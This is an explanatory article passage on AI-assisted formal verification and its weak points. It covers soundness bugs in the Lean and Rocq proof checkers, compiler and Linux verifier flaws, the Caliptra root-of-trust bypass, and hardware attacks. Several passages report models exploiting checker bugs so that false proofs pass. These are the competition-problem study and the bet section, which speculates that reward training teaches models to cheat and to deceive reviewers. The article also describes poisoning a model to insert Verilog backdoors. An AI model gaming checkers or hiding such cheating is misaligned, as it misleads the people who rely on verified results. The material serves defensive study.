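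### What Ana still has to worry about

Even if all of DeepMind's specifications are right, somebody who takes Ana's unlocked phone can still open Signal and read her chats. Deleting old keys protects messages that a thief has recorded from the network, but it doesn't remove the readable copies stored on the phone. Spyware that stays on the phone also prevents the recovery described above, because it can copy each new secret as soon as the phone creates it.

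Ana may also be talking to the wrong person. When she starts a chat, her app asks Signal's server for Ben's public key. According to Trail of Bits (2026), a compromised server could send an attacker's key instead. Ana's app would then encrypt her messages correctly, but for the attacker. She and Ben can detect this by comparing their "safety numbers" in person or over another trusted channel. Signal has also introduced Automatic Key Verification, which checks keys without this comparison and relies on three outside auditors, one of which Trail of Bits runs. Quantum computers could make impersonation easier. Libnanews notes that PQXDH, the protocol that starts a conversation, keeps messages secret from them but still relies on older mathematics to confirm who is taking part.

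A malicious update could expose Ana's messages without changing the encryption. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof probably wouldn't catch extra code in the app that copies them. Such code could read each message after libsignal has decrypted it, and every theorem about libsignal would still be true. To rule this out, somebody would have to prove that the rest of the app never passes on messages without permission, and Ana's phone would have to confirm that it is running the exact version covered by that proof.

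## AI attacks on proof checkers and compilers

The proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries are only as reliable as Lean and Rocq, the programs that checked them. Kleppmann sees little harm in a model inventing nonsense while it looks for a proof. He describes the checker as a small program that is itself verified, which makes it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker".

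Kleppmann made this argument in December 2025. By the end of July 2026, an invalid proof produced with AI assistance had passed both Lean's kernel and an independently written one.

### Accidental errors and deliberate searches

Kleppmann's argument assumes that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A soundness bug makes the checker accept some invalid ones, but a model that makes an accidental mistake is very unlikely to produce one of them. However, a model that tries variation after variation until the checker accepts one will stop at the first accepted file, whether or not it is a valid proof. If the statement is false, no valid proof exists, so the checker can accept a file only because of a bug.

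*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) measured this effect on 659 competition problems. One small model sometimes exploited a bug in an old version of Lean that hid a gap in the proof. The researchers had Lean list what each accepted proof depended on, and removed any proof that relied on the placeholder for a missing proof.

| Search budget | Accepted by Lean | Genuine after the audit | Removed |
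|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

Quadrupling the budget produced one more genuine proof and four more false ones when the model wrote whole proofs at once. A more elaborate search produced 11 false proofs with the smaller budget and 19 with the larger. These numbers are small. Two other models produced no false proofs, so the problem depends on the model as well as the search.

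### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under a repeated procedure. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture in nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a researcher who works on verified proof checkers, published an invalid Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces the Lean developers' explanation, which involves two unrelated bugs.

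Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel checks that every part of a long expression has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a date. The first bug was in how the kernel checked definitions like this simplified one:

```
Labelled(A, label) = item(A)
Tree = leaf  or  node(Labelled(Tree, X))
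```

The first line defines a wrapper that holds one item of type A. Its label is a "phantom" parameter, which nothing inside the wrapper uses. The second line defines a tree as either a leaf or a node that holds a wrapped tree. `Tree` is a nested inductive type because it appears inside another type in its own definition.

To process this definition, Lean's kernel generated a private version of the wrapper just for trees, `LabelledTree = item(Tree)`, and checked that version. The label X does not appear in it, so the kernel never checked X. An attacker could replace X with an expression that makes no sense, and the kernel would still accept the definition.

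Ordinary users never noticed because Lean's frontend, which reads the source text, checks X before passing the definition to the kernel. But Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. A metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel, as the one in the Collatz file did.

Lean's kernel skipped X, but Nanoda checked it, so the file had to exploit a second bug, in Nanoda. In this file, X was an instruction to read a field of a record, roughly "take the first field of w, which is a record of type C", but w actually had a different type, W. Nanoda didn't compare the type named in the instruction with the real type of w, so the same expression got past both checkers.

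Confusing two types in this way can make a false statement provable. Suppose the first field of a C must contain a proof of something false, so nobody can build a C. If w is an ordinary record with a harmless first field, reading w as a C relabels that harmless value as a proof of the false statement. The actual route is more complicated. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a separate attack that also needed two expressions with the same hash and ended with a proof that 0 = 1.

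Kiran Gopinathan, whose AI agent had found the overflow in Lean's runtime, reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers published a fix an hour later, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the repaired release to the same day. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier, after Jeremy Chen reported it independently, so the Collatz file passed only an outdated version of Nanoda.

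skybrian reports that Kumar considers this timing a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that people found both bugs at about the same time because models had recently become good enough to find them. If the model had seen the report, users who were slow to update Nanoda were giving attackers half of the exploit.

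### Why one contradiction proves everything

An attacker who can prove that 0 = 1 can prove any other statement too. For example, the faulty bank transfer from the beginning takes 100 from the receiver's account. Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by 100 gives 0 = 100, so the attacker can prove that the receiver lost nothing and that the function follows the rule, even though it breaks it.

This works for any contradiction. Suppose a checker accepts both A and "not A", and let B be any statement. Since A holds, "A or B" holds. Since "not A" also holds, B must hold. In Lean, `False` is a statement that should have no proof, and a proof of it yields a proof of any other statement in one step.

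*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that a logic free of contradictions cannot prove a false safety claim of the form "no input makes program P break its rule". If the claim were false, some input x would make P break the rule after a finite number of steps. Those steps could be written out as a proof in the logic that x breaks the rule. If the logic also proved the safety claim, it would contain a contradiction.

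A proof of `False` is therefore the standard way to demonstrate a soundness bug. Finding such a proof does not show that any earlier proof is wrong. Brossard says organisations should recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel, which takes computing time but little human work.

### Eight soundness bugs in a month

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight bugs that their release notes describe as definite soundness bugs, including the Collatz bug. The first was the one Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers say an attacker could exploit it only by running a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible.

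Lean's developers recommend Comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. It runs the untrusted file in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks it against the statement the user wanted to prove. Hulin's bug did not affect Comparator, but the Collatz bug did. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three further soundness bugs, one of which also got past Comparator unless the user added an outside checker such as Nanoda.

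Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the other three bugs, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes how they worked:

- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Its test is never wrong when it returns yes, but it sometimes returns no for equal expressions. To save time, the kernel remembered that a equals b and b equals c, and concluded that a equals c, even where the direct test would have returned no. The result therefore depended on the order of the comparisons.
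- **Data taken out of proofs.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so nobody may extract data from a proof. Otherwise, a proof containing 0 and another containing 1 would give 0 = 1. When the kernel could not tell whether something was a statement, it wrongly treated it as ordinary data and skipped this protection.
- **A counter that wrapped around.** Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, so that the kernel used memory it had already released.

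Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows how an attacker could exploit the first of these. The kernel processes a definition in several passes. In the test file, a comparison succeeds in one pass and fails in another, which produces a function that expects four arguments and a rule that supplies only three. The function then takes the next argument in place of the missing one, which leads to a proof of `False`.

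The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that all three bugs need deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, so they don't endanger mathematicians who check their own ordinary work. But an AI that has been rewarded for getting past the checker is an untrusted source. "This is going to keep happening," Leonardo de Moura commented after the Collatz case, as quoted by Brossard.

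Rocq has had similar problems. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel, the program that accepted Anthropic's 239 no-crash proofs. Anyone confirming those proofs should therefore note their Rocq version.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the extra axiom

Some false proofs in Lean don't need a kernel bug. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a false proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines of Lean.

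Trail of Bits's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exploits a bug in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty string, and Lean's mathematical definition of it does. The compiled version, which runs faster, returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled version to prove that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results implied that an empty string was equal to a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem followed from that contradiction.

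Lean's kernel depends on compiled code only when a user requests it with a command called `native_decide`. Lean then records the compiled program's answer as an additional axiom, a statement accepted without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem. For the false proof, it listed the three axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics uses and a fourth whose name contained `native_decide`.

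Trail of Bits found the bug while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch between the two versions of the function within five days.

Checking the axioms would have exposed this proof immediately, and the same check removed the false competition proofs. But it does not catch proofs that exploit a kernel bug. In Brossard's attack, Lean reported that the theorem 0 = 1 depended on no axioms, because the kernel had accepted the proof as complete.

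### Compilers and the Linux verifier

Most developers never use Lean or Rocq, but many rely on other tools that certify code as safe. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of having a model look for logic bugs. After a benchmark on known bugs, the researchers looked for new ones in several targets, including two tools that certify code.

One was the eBPF verifier in Linux. Linux lets users with the right permissions load small programs into the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake in one of these programs could give an attacker control of the whole machine, so the verifier first checks that the program can run safely. Suppose a program reads entry i of a table with 16 entries. The verifier works out which values i can have and accepts the program if they all lie between 0 and 15. If a bug makes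 the verifier calculate a range of 0 to 15 when i can really reach 31, it accepts a program that can read beyond the table.

Claude found more than 100 bugs in the verifier, according to Help Net Security, by attempting an "informal correctness proof". It tried to argue step by step that the code was correct and looked for bugs where the argument failed. The count does not separate bugs that let dangerous programs through, the only kind that directly helps an attacker, from others, such as those that reject safe programs. By the time Anthropic published the results in December 2026, the Linux maintainers had fixed the bug it described in detail.

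The same method produced several dozen findings in the Rust compiler. Rust's main attraction is that its compiler rejects code that could use memory incorrectly, unless the programmer marks that code with the word `unsafe`. One of Claude's findings was a program that read memory after releasing it, even though none of its code was marked `unsafe`. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that the program has five lines and that the bug was more than seven years old. The maintainers were still working on a fix when Anthropic published.

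A programmer is unlikely to write those five lines by accident, or somebody would probably have noticed sooner. But an attacker who contributes code to a Rust project could write them deliberately. Reviewers looking for memory errors tend to concentrate on the sections marked `unsafe`, and this code would not be in one.

A compiler can also accept a correct program and translate it wrongly. In *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (May 2026), Lebar describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that examined LLVM, a set of compiler components that Rust and many other languages use. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, including many mistranslations, but somebody still has to confirm them and decide which are serious. A few days later, Lebar estimated that a newer model had cut the cost of finding each serious bug to perhaps a fifth, with a very large margin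 of error.

Mistranslations could undermine lean-zip's theorem, but not the proofs about the compiled code of Signal and the 123 libraries.

### Several checkers, small checkers and verified checkers

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that "this kernel never accepts a proof of `False`" is itself a safety claim about a program. Developers can support it by checking each proof with a second program, keeping the kernel small enough for people to examine, or proving the kernel correct.

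A second checker forces the attacker to find a flaw in each checker and exploit both flaws with the same file. The record of two alternative checkers for Lean, Nanoda and lean4lean (a version of the kernel written in Lean itself), shows how much this helps.

| Flaw in Lean's official kernel | Nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter (Collatz) | Accepted the file until its own, unrelated bug was repaired | Had the same flaw |
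| Remembered comparisons | Rejected both of OpenAI's exploits | Rejects Lean's test file |
| Data taken out of proofs | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected, according to Lean's developers |

Either checker alone would have missed something. Lean4lean had the Collatz flaw because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel, so it was not an independent check on that part. Lean's public test page shows results for 18 programs run on the file for the remembered-comparisons bug. Twelve rejected it and four accepted it, including an old version of the official kernel. The names of several other programs suggest that they derive from Nanoda, so the 12 rejections may represent far fewer than 12 independent checks.

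Separate checkers can also share a component. The Lean Language Reference warns that old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, contain bugs that can make Lean accept something false. Some of Lean's Linux releases used such a version. Only a checker that does its arithmetic without GMP would catch the error.

The second remedy is a smaller kernel. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) used HOL Light, a proof checker whose kernel has a few hundred lines. Every other part of HOL Light must build its proofs from the kernel's basic steps, so a bug elsewhere can stop a proof but cannot make a false one pass. Lean's kernel itself handles complicated features such as nested inductive types, which led to the Collatz bug. Breitner developed a tool that translates such types into simpler ones, and according to The Lean Language Reference, the tool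 catches both of OpenAI's exploits for the remembered comparisons.

A small kernel is easier to examine but not automatically correct. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the system used for the seL4 proof. The programming language a kernel is written in can also undermine it. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), HOL Light's language once allowed a program to change a piece of text after creating it. An attacker could prove a true theorem and then edit it to state something else, without exploiting the kernel's own code.

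Kumar helped to build an example of the third remedy, a checker that is itself verified. He, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light, in a 2022 paper listed in *HOL in HOL* (2026). Candle continues earlier work on CakeML and its verified compiler, which aimed for an unbroken chain of proofs from the logic to the machine code. A mistake like the one in Lean's kernel would have made Candle's correctness proof fail. Kumar also had a commercial reason to draw attention to Lean's bug, since he reportedly used the Collatz file to launch a company that relies on Candle.

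Kleppmann's description of the checker as verified fits Candle, but not the Lean kernel that accepted the Collatz file. People are trying to prove lean4lean correct, but they haven't finished some parts, including inductive types. Candle can't check Lean proofs directly because it uses a different logic, so somebody would first have to translate them.

Even a verified proof checker rests on assumptions that have to be trusted. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *Developments in Formal Proofs* explains that researchers who want to verify HOL's logic within HOL therefore have to add an axiom, and then trust the stronger system that results. They also need a proof checker to check their proof about the proof checker. These are much smaller worries than a missing check in a kernel, because an attacker would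 need a contradiction in logic that experts have studied for decades, or a flaw in the processor.

### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether people will still be able to recognise flawed AI-generated proofs. The pessimist wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. A misleading theorem statement or a bug in Lean counts as a flaw. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

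The pessimist's main argument is that training may unintentionally teach models to cheat. AI companies want models that are good at proofs, and Lean makes it easy to reward a model automatically for every proof that passes. Models trained with rewards often learn to cheat, which here means finding soundness bugs. The pessimist wonders whether some of OpenAI's bug reports began this way rather than as a deliberate search. If training also rewards a model for getting its cheating past human or automated reviewers, the model may learn to deceive them too.

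The optimist, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. But an exploit that passes Comparator has to work as plain data, which experts can examine without running any of the attacker's code. They can then test it in many ways, and at least one test usually exposes a trick that gets past the kernel. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition in the Collatz file as ordinary source text, Lean's frontend immediately reports an error. The optimist is more worried about a small exploit hidden among millions of lines.

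So far, the Collatz case supports the optimist's view, since both reviewers and Claude could tell that the file's proof was fake. But Kumar had not seriously tried to hide the exploit, and a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture was certain to attract experts. A false proof that an image decoder never crashes would attract far less attention, because everybody would already expect that result. If it were as long as Claude's typical no-crash proof, the exploit could be anywhere in about 600,000 lines, and the first sign of trouble might be an image that crashes the decoder.

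## Secure hardware: the Caliptra root of trust and chips designed with AI

The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries assume that the processor follows its instruction set and that its memory holds the verified program. Chip makers protect the second assumption with a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks all other firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device) before it runs. In December 2026, Anthropic published a flaw that an AI agent had found by reviewing the source code of Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips.

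### How a root of trust starts a computer

When a chip powers up, it can't rely on anything in ordinary storage, because somebody may have replaced the contents while the power was off. It begins with code in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory builds into the circuit. A secure start typically goes like this:

1. The root of trust runs its ROM code.
2. The ROM code copies the first piece of replaceable firmware into protected memory and computes its hash.
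3. It checks the manufacturer's digital signature on that firmware against a key fixed in the chip.
4. If the signature is valid, it records the hash (a "measurement") and runs the firmware. Otherwise it stops.
5. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.
6. When another computer asks what the chip is running, the chip sends its measurements, signed with a key that no other chip has. Engineers call this attestation.

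If the ROM is correct and each piece checks the next one correctly, only signed firmware runs. The ROM runs first, so later checks can't make up for a mistake in it.

A signature shows who released the firmware but doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Even a perfect root of trust would have accepted a signed copy of the flawed firmware.

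### Who builds Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in October 2022 as a ready-made block that designers place inside a larger chip, such as a server processor, a graphics chip or a storage drive. Larabel (2022), in *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust*, notes that the companies published the circuit design as well as the firmware, and deliberately kept the scope small. The project now belongs to the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists its basic jobs as giving the chip an identity, measuring what it starts and attesting to the result. Version 2 added responsibility for updates and recovery.

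Manufacturers are supposed to adopt the code unchanged. This lets many companies benefit from one careful review, but it also spreads any flaw the reviewers miss. Microsoft paid for such a review in August and September 2023, when Caliptra was at version 0.9, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). Caliptra has since reached products. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells components for it, says that ASPEED, a leading maker of server management chips, uses it.

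### An address that the ROM did not check

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's agent found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. This is probably the flaw in *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, NVD. The entry closely matches the description but doesn't list who found the flaw.

The flaw in that entry is in the ROM. During an update, new firmware sits in a staging area, a region of memory outside Caliptra's own. The ROM receives the address of this area, verifies the firmware there and loads it. But it failed to compare the address with the one fixed in the chip's hardware settings, so an attacker could direct it to memory whose contents could still change after verification.

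The ROM verifies the signature on firmware m₁, then moments later loads and runs firmware m₂. The update is secure only if m₁ = m₂, which nothing guarantees in unprotected memory. If they differ, attestation still reports the hash of m₁, so a computer checking what the chip is running is wrongly assured that it is the verified firmware.

A proof that the ROM rejects every firmware image with a bad signature would have succeeded on the faulty version, because the signature check itself worked. The specification has to cover the firmware that runs. Caliptra's developers wrote the ROM in Rust, but memory safety did not help because this was a logic bug, like the unchecked return address in Cloudflare's library.

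An attacker first needs control of the firmware on another small processor in the same chip. Partly for this reason, the Caliptra project rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10. But a root of trust is meant to catch compromised firmware elsewhere in the chip, so it should withstand this kind of attacker.

### What "patched" means for a ROM

Anthropic's flaw had a patch before publication. If it is the one in the database, the patch does little for anyone who already owns an affected chip. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 as affected and 2.1.2 as safe. A manufacturer can build the new ROM into future chips but can't put it into finished ones. At most, it might limit the danger in finished chips by blocking access to the unprotected memory.

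There may be few chips with the faulty ROM. ABI Research's *Caliptra 2.1 RTL Released by CHIPS Alliance* dates the release of the 2.1 circuit design to October 2025, ten months before the flaw became public, and a data-centre chip usually takes longer than that to reach mass production. The public entries don't list any products that contain it.

Another flaw from 2026 was rated more severe than the ROM flaw but is easier to repair, because owners can install corrected firmware on chips they already have. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes a mistake in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which misread the result of a check during an update and could let unverified firmware onto the neighbouring processor. Nvidia's security researchers found the flaw, which scored 7.2 for severity.

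Even this can be slow. Anthropic expects the EDK II fix to take months to reach servers in use.

In June 2026, the research company Paradigm Shift published a flaw in the start-up ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which are in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 series. According to iGuides' *В миллионах iPhone обнаружена «вечная» уязвимость. Эти дыры никакие обновления не закроют*, the flaw lets an attacker run unsigned code at start-up, and no update can remove it from those phones. Apple's chips from the A14 onwards don't have it. In the same month, Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) warned that the ROM in four of the company's chips could accept an invalid signature because it did not fully check that the signature's two numbers were within the allowed range.

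### From hardware code to silicon

A language model asked to design a secure chip produces text, usually in Verilog, a hardware description language. Verilog looks like a program, but it describes circuits that all operate at the same time. Turning it into a chip takes several more steps, and designers can check different things at each one.

| Stage | Result | What designers can establish |
|---|---|---|
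| Hardware code | Registers, which store bits, and the logic between them | A proof that stated properties hold for every sequence of inputs |
| Synthesis | A network of logic gates | A proof that the gates compute the same thing as the code |
| Layout | The position of every transistor and wire | An automatic comparison with the gates, and a calculation that signals arrive in time |
| Manufacture | The chip | Test results, but no proof |

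Take a register that holds a chip's security settings. The start-up code writes the settings and then locks them until the next restart:

```
on every clock tick:
    if lock_request:
        locked = 1
    if write and (not locked or debug):
        settings = data
```

The designer states a property: if `locked` is 1 before a tick, `settings` is the same after it. A formal tool looks for a sequence of inputs that violates this property and finds a short one, which locks the register, switches on debug mode and then writes to the register. Semiconductor Engineering's *Corner-Case Bug Hunting for RISC-V* explains that such tools produce either a proof or a counterexample without hand-written test inputs. The designer would then remove the debug-mode exception or decide that engineers need it.

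This is easier than verifying software in one respect. Rice's theorem is about programs that can use unlimited memory, but a circuit with n bits of storage has at most 2ⁿ states, so a tool could in principle check every reachable state and always get an answer. The register above, with 32 bits of settings and one lock bit, has about 8.6 billion states. A circuit with a thousand bits has around 10³⁰¹, so tools have to reason about large groups of states at once, and they can still run out of time or memory.

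Chip makers also have decades of practice at checking their designs, because their mistakes are expensive. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Hardware companies have used formal checks on arithmetic circuits ever since. *Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced* cites an estimate that verification of all kinds takes 53% of the hardware design cycle. Yet Semiconductor Engineering complains that companies still ship bugs in simple designs that formal tools could have checked exhaustively within hours.

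A whole processor needs a larger specification. Engineers commonly run the same programs on the new design and on a trusted reference model and look for differences. But Malik and Yan point out that a difference isn't always a bug, because instruction-set manuals leave some behaviour open. One real bug can also cause differences in many programs, so the tools keep reporting it.

### What AI delivers when asked for a chip

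AI systems can already design processors that work. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2025 that their QiMeng system had designed two. The first took five hours and was about as fast as Intel's 486 from around 1990. The second roughly matched the Arm Cortex-A53, a 2012 design found in many cheap phones. In March 2026, the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word request into a complete layout for a small RISC-V processor in 12 hours. Verkor tested this processor only in simulation.

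These results show that the processors run ordinary programs at a certain speed, but are weak evidence about security. QiMeng built its first processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs, which have the same limits as tests.

Researchers started measuring the security of AI-written hardware code later than that of AI-written software. *HardSecBench* (2026) tests whether models write hardware code that, like Cloudflare's library, works for honest users but has security flaws. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) focuses on security requirements that a request implies but doesn't state. For example, a request for "a settings register with a lock and a debug port" doesn't specify whether debug mode may override the lock. Code that allows the override and code that blocks it both pass a test that locks the register and then tries an ordinary write.

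*HardSecBench* also points to research on other risks. A model may invent details of a circuit, or reproduce confidential designs from its training data.

Models have had trouble finding flaws in Verilog too. *VerilogLAVD* (2025) attributes this to a weak grasp of how Verilog code is structured, and reports that giving a model extra security knowledge tends to produce false alarms. It instead turns the code into a graph and has the model write rules for searching it. *LASHED* (2025) likewise combines a model with conventional analysis tools. Both studies are more than a year old, and newer models may well do better. If the Caliptra flaw was the one in the ROM, though, finding it doesn't prove this, because the agent would have been reading Rust, not Verilog.

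Caspia Technologies (2026) examined Caliptra's circuits with a partly AI-driven analyser, which it sells, and reports finding 10 critical problems and more than 50 high-priority ones in over 300,000 lines of hardware code. Its announcement describes only one type of problem in any detail, so outsiders can't tell how many of the findings would help an attacker.

Provers could reduce the dependence on such searches. Harmonic, a start-up with $295 million in funding, has released a version of its AI agent Aristotle that works with C and Verilog. Inc. Russia reports that chip makers including Nvidia are testing it, but gives no results. An agent like this could do much of the work of proving properties, but a person would still have to decide whether debug mode may override the lock.

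In some methods, the model writes the property the circuit must satisfy, and ordinary software generates the circuit. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) cites one in which the model writes a logical formula and a fixed procedure converts it into Verilog. The circuit then matches the formula, so if the model misunderstood the request, the mistake is in the formula.

A chip can also be secure in the sense that it protects faulty software. Apple's M5 has a feature called Memory Integrity Enforcement, which detects and blocks attempts to corrupt memory. Apple reportedly spent nearly five years on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Helps Crack Apple M5 Security Within A Week* (2026) describes how the security firm Calif got past it with two bugs and an exploit that took less than a week to develop. Claude found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known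 types. Getting past the hardware protection was a new problem, and Calif says it took considerable human expertise.

### Spectre and the limits of an instruction set

A processor can implement its instruction set correctly and still leak secrets. Researchers announced Spectre, the best-known example, in January 2018. Sturton notes in *Hardware is the New Software* that it affects almost every modern processor.

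An instruction set defines the result of each instruction but usually not how long it takes. Designers use this freedom to make processors faster. When a program reaches a condition, the processor guesses the outcome and carries on before it knows the answer. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results. Consider this code, where `table` has 16 entries:

```
if i < 16:
    a = table[i]
    b = other[a]
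```

If i is 1,000, the program should skip both reads, but a processor that predicts wrongly performs them anyway. It reads a value s from beyond the table, perhaps part of a password, and then fetches entry s of `other`. When it detects the mistake, it discards a and b, as the instruction set requires. But a copy of entry s remains in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Reading that entry later takes less time than reading the others, so timing the reads reveals s.

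One could prove that this processor implements its instruction set, because registers and memory end up with the right contents. One could also prove that the program never reads beyond its table, even though the processor would still make that read temporarily. The seL4 proofs have the same gap because their model leaves out timing.

A specification can cover such leaks. Researchers have proposed contracts between hardware and software that state what a program's execution may reveal. Let K(p, s) be the information that the contract allows program p to reveal when it runs with secret s, and let H(p, s) be everything an attacker can measure on the real chip. The chip satisfies the contract if:

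> For all p, s and s′: if K(p, s) = K(p, s′), then H(p, s) = H(p, s′).

In other words, if two secrets look the same under the contract, they must look the same to the attacker. Suppose the contract allows a program to reveal only the addresses it reads when every guess is correct. When i is 1,000, the code above reads nothing, so K is the same for every secret. On a processor with the Spectre flaw, H depends on s, so the chip breaks the contract.

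At first, researchers could prove this property only for small models of processors with toy instruction sets. They have also built tools that test commercial processors by running many generated programs and comparing the measurements. A chip designer, human or AI, can therefore aim at a precise definition of "no timing leaks". The definition covers only what H includes, so if H contains cache timing but not power consumption, a chip can satisfy the contract and still leak its keys to someone who measures its power use.

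### Lasers, voltage drops and extra gates

In a fault injection attack, someone with physical access to a chip makes its circuits produce wrong results, for example with a laser pulse or a sudden drop in voltage. Researchers at Ledger Donjon, a cryptocurrency wallet maker's security laboratory, used a laser to attack the secure chip TROPIC01. Its maker, Tropic Square, confirms that the attack exploits a weakness in the chip's fixed start-up code and lets an attacker load other firmware in a laboratory.

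Ordinary proofs about circuits assume that every gate works, but designers can allow for a limited number of faults. Suppose a controller stores "locked" as 00 and "unlocked" as 01. A single flipped bit then unlocks it. If it instead uses 0000 and 1111 and treats every other pattern as an alarm, an attacker has to flip four bits at once. Designers can prove that no three flips unlock this version, but no proof can establish how many bits a laser will flip. Caspia described only one type of problem in Caliptra, which was bit patterns that were too easy to flip from one to another.

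A fault in one component can also defeat a protection elsewhere in the computer. Windows can protect a disk with a six-digit PIN, and after 32 failed guesses, a security module in the processor allows only one attempt every ten minutes. Trying all million PINs would take 19 years. The module stores its count of failures on a separate memory chip. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* describes how researchers from the Technical University of Berlin used a short voltage drop to extract a secret key from one company's memory chips. With that key, they can repeatedly restore an old count, which cuts the worst case to about 20 days. On AMD processors they didn't need the voltage drop, because the processor never confirmed that a protective counter had gone up.

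The attacker needs physical access to the computer and custom equipment. Users can defend against the attack simply by adding two digits to their PIN. That makes a hundred times as many possible PINs, so trying them all at the same speed would take about five and a half years.

Attackers may also work within the chip maker's own supply chain. Most chip companies send their layouts to another firm to manufacture, and somebody there could add a few gates that unlock the chip when it receives a particular 64-bit number. Ordinary tests would almost certainly never try that number. Engineers can grind down a finished chip and photograph its layers, but this destroys the chip and can't establish whether the next one has been altered.

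AI gives attackers an earlier chance to insert a backdoor, before the design reaches the factory. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) describes how attackers can poison a model's training data so that the model inserts a backdoor whenever a request contains a certain pattern. That backdoor is in the Verilog, so a formal verification tool can find it if a designer has stated the rule it breaks. A proof about the Verilog doesn't cover gates added at the factory, because those gates aren't in the Verilog.

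## Project Glasswing: finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's agent found the Caliptra flaw for people who wanted to repair it, but an attacker could have used the same search. Both sides start by looking for an input that makes a product break its own rules. With the faulty bank transfer, the bank's developers could use the amount −100 as a test case, and a dishonest customer could use it to steal. The developers then have to correct the code without breaking anything else, release a new version and get people to install it. The attacker has to turn the flaw into something useful, such as control of the computer, and get past any other protections.

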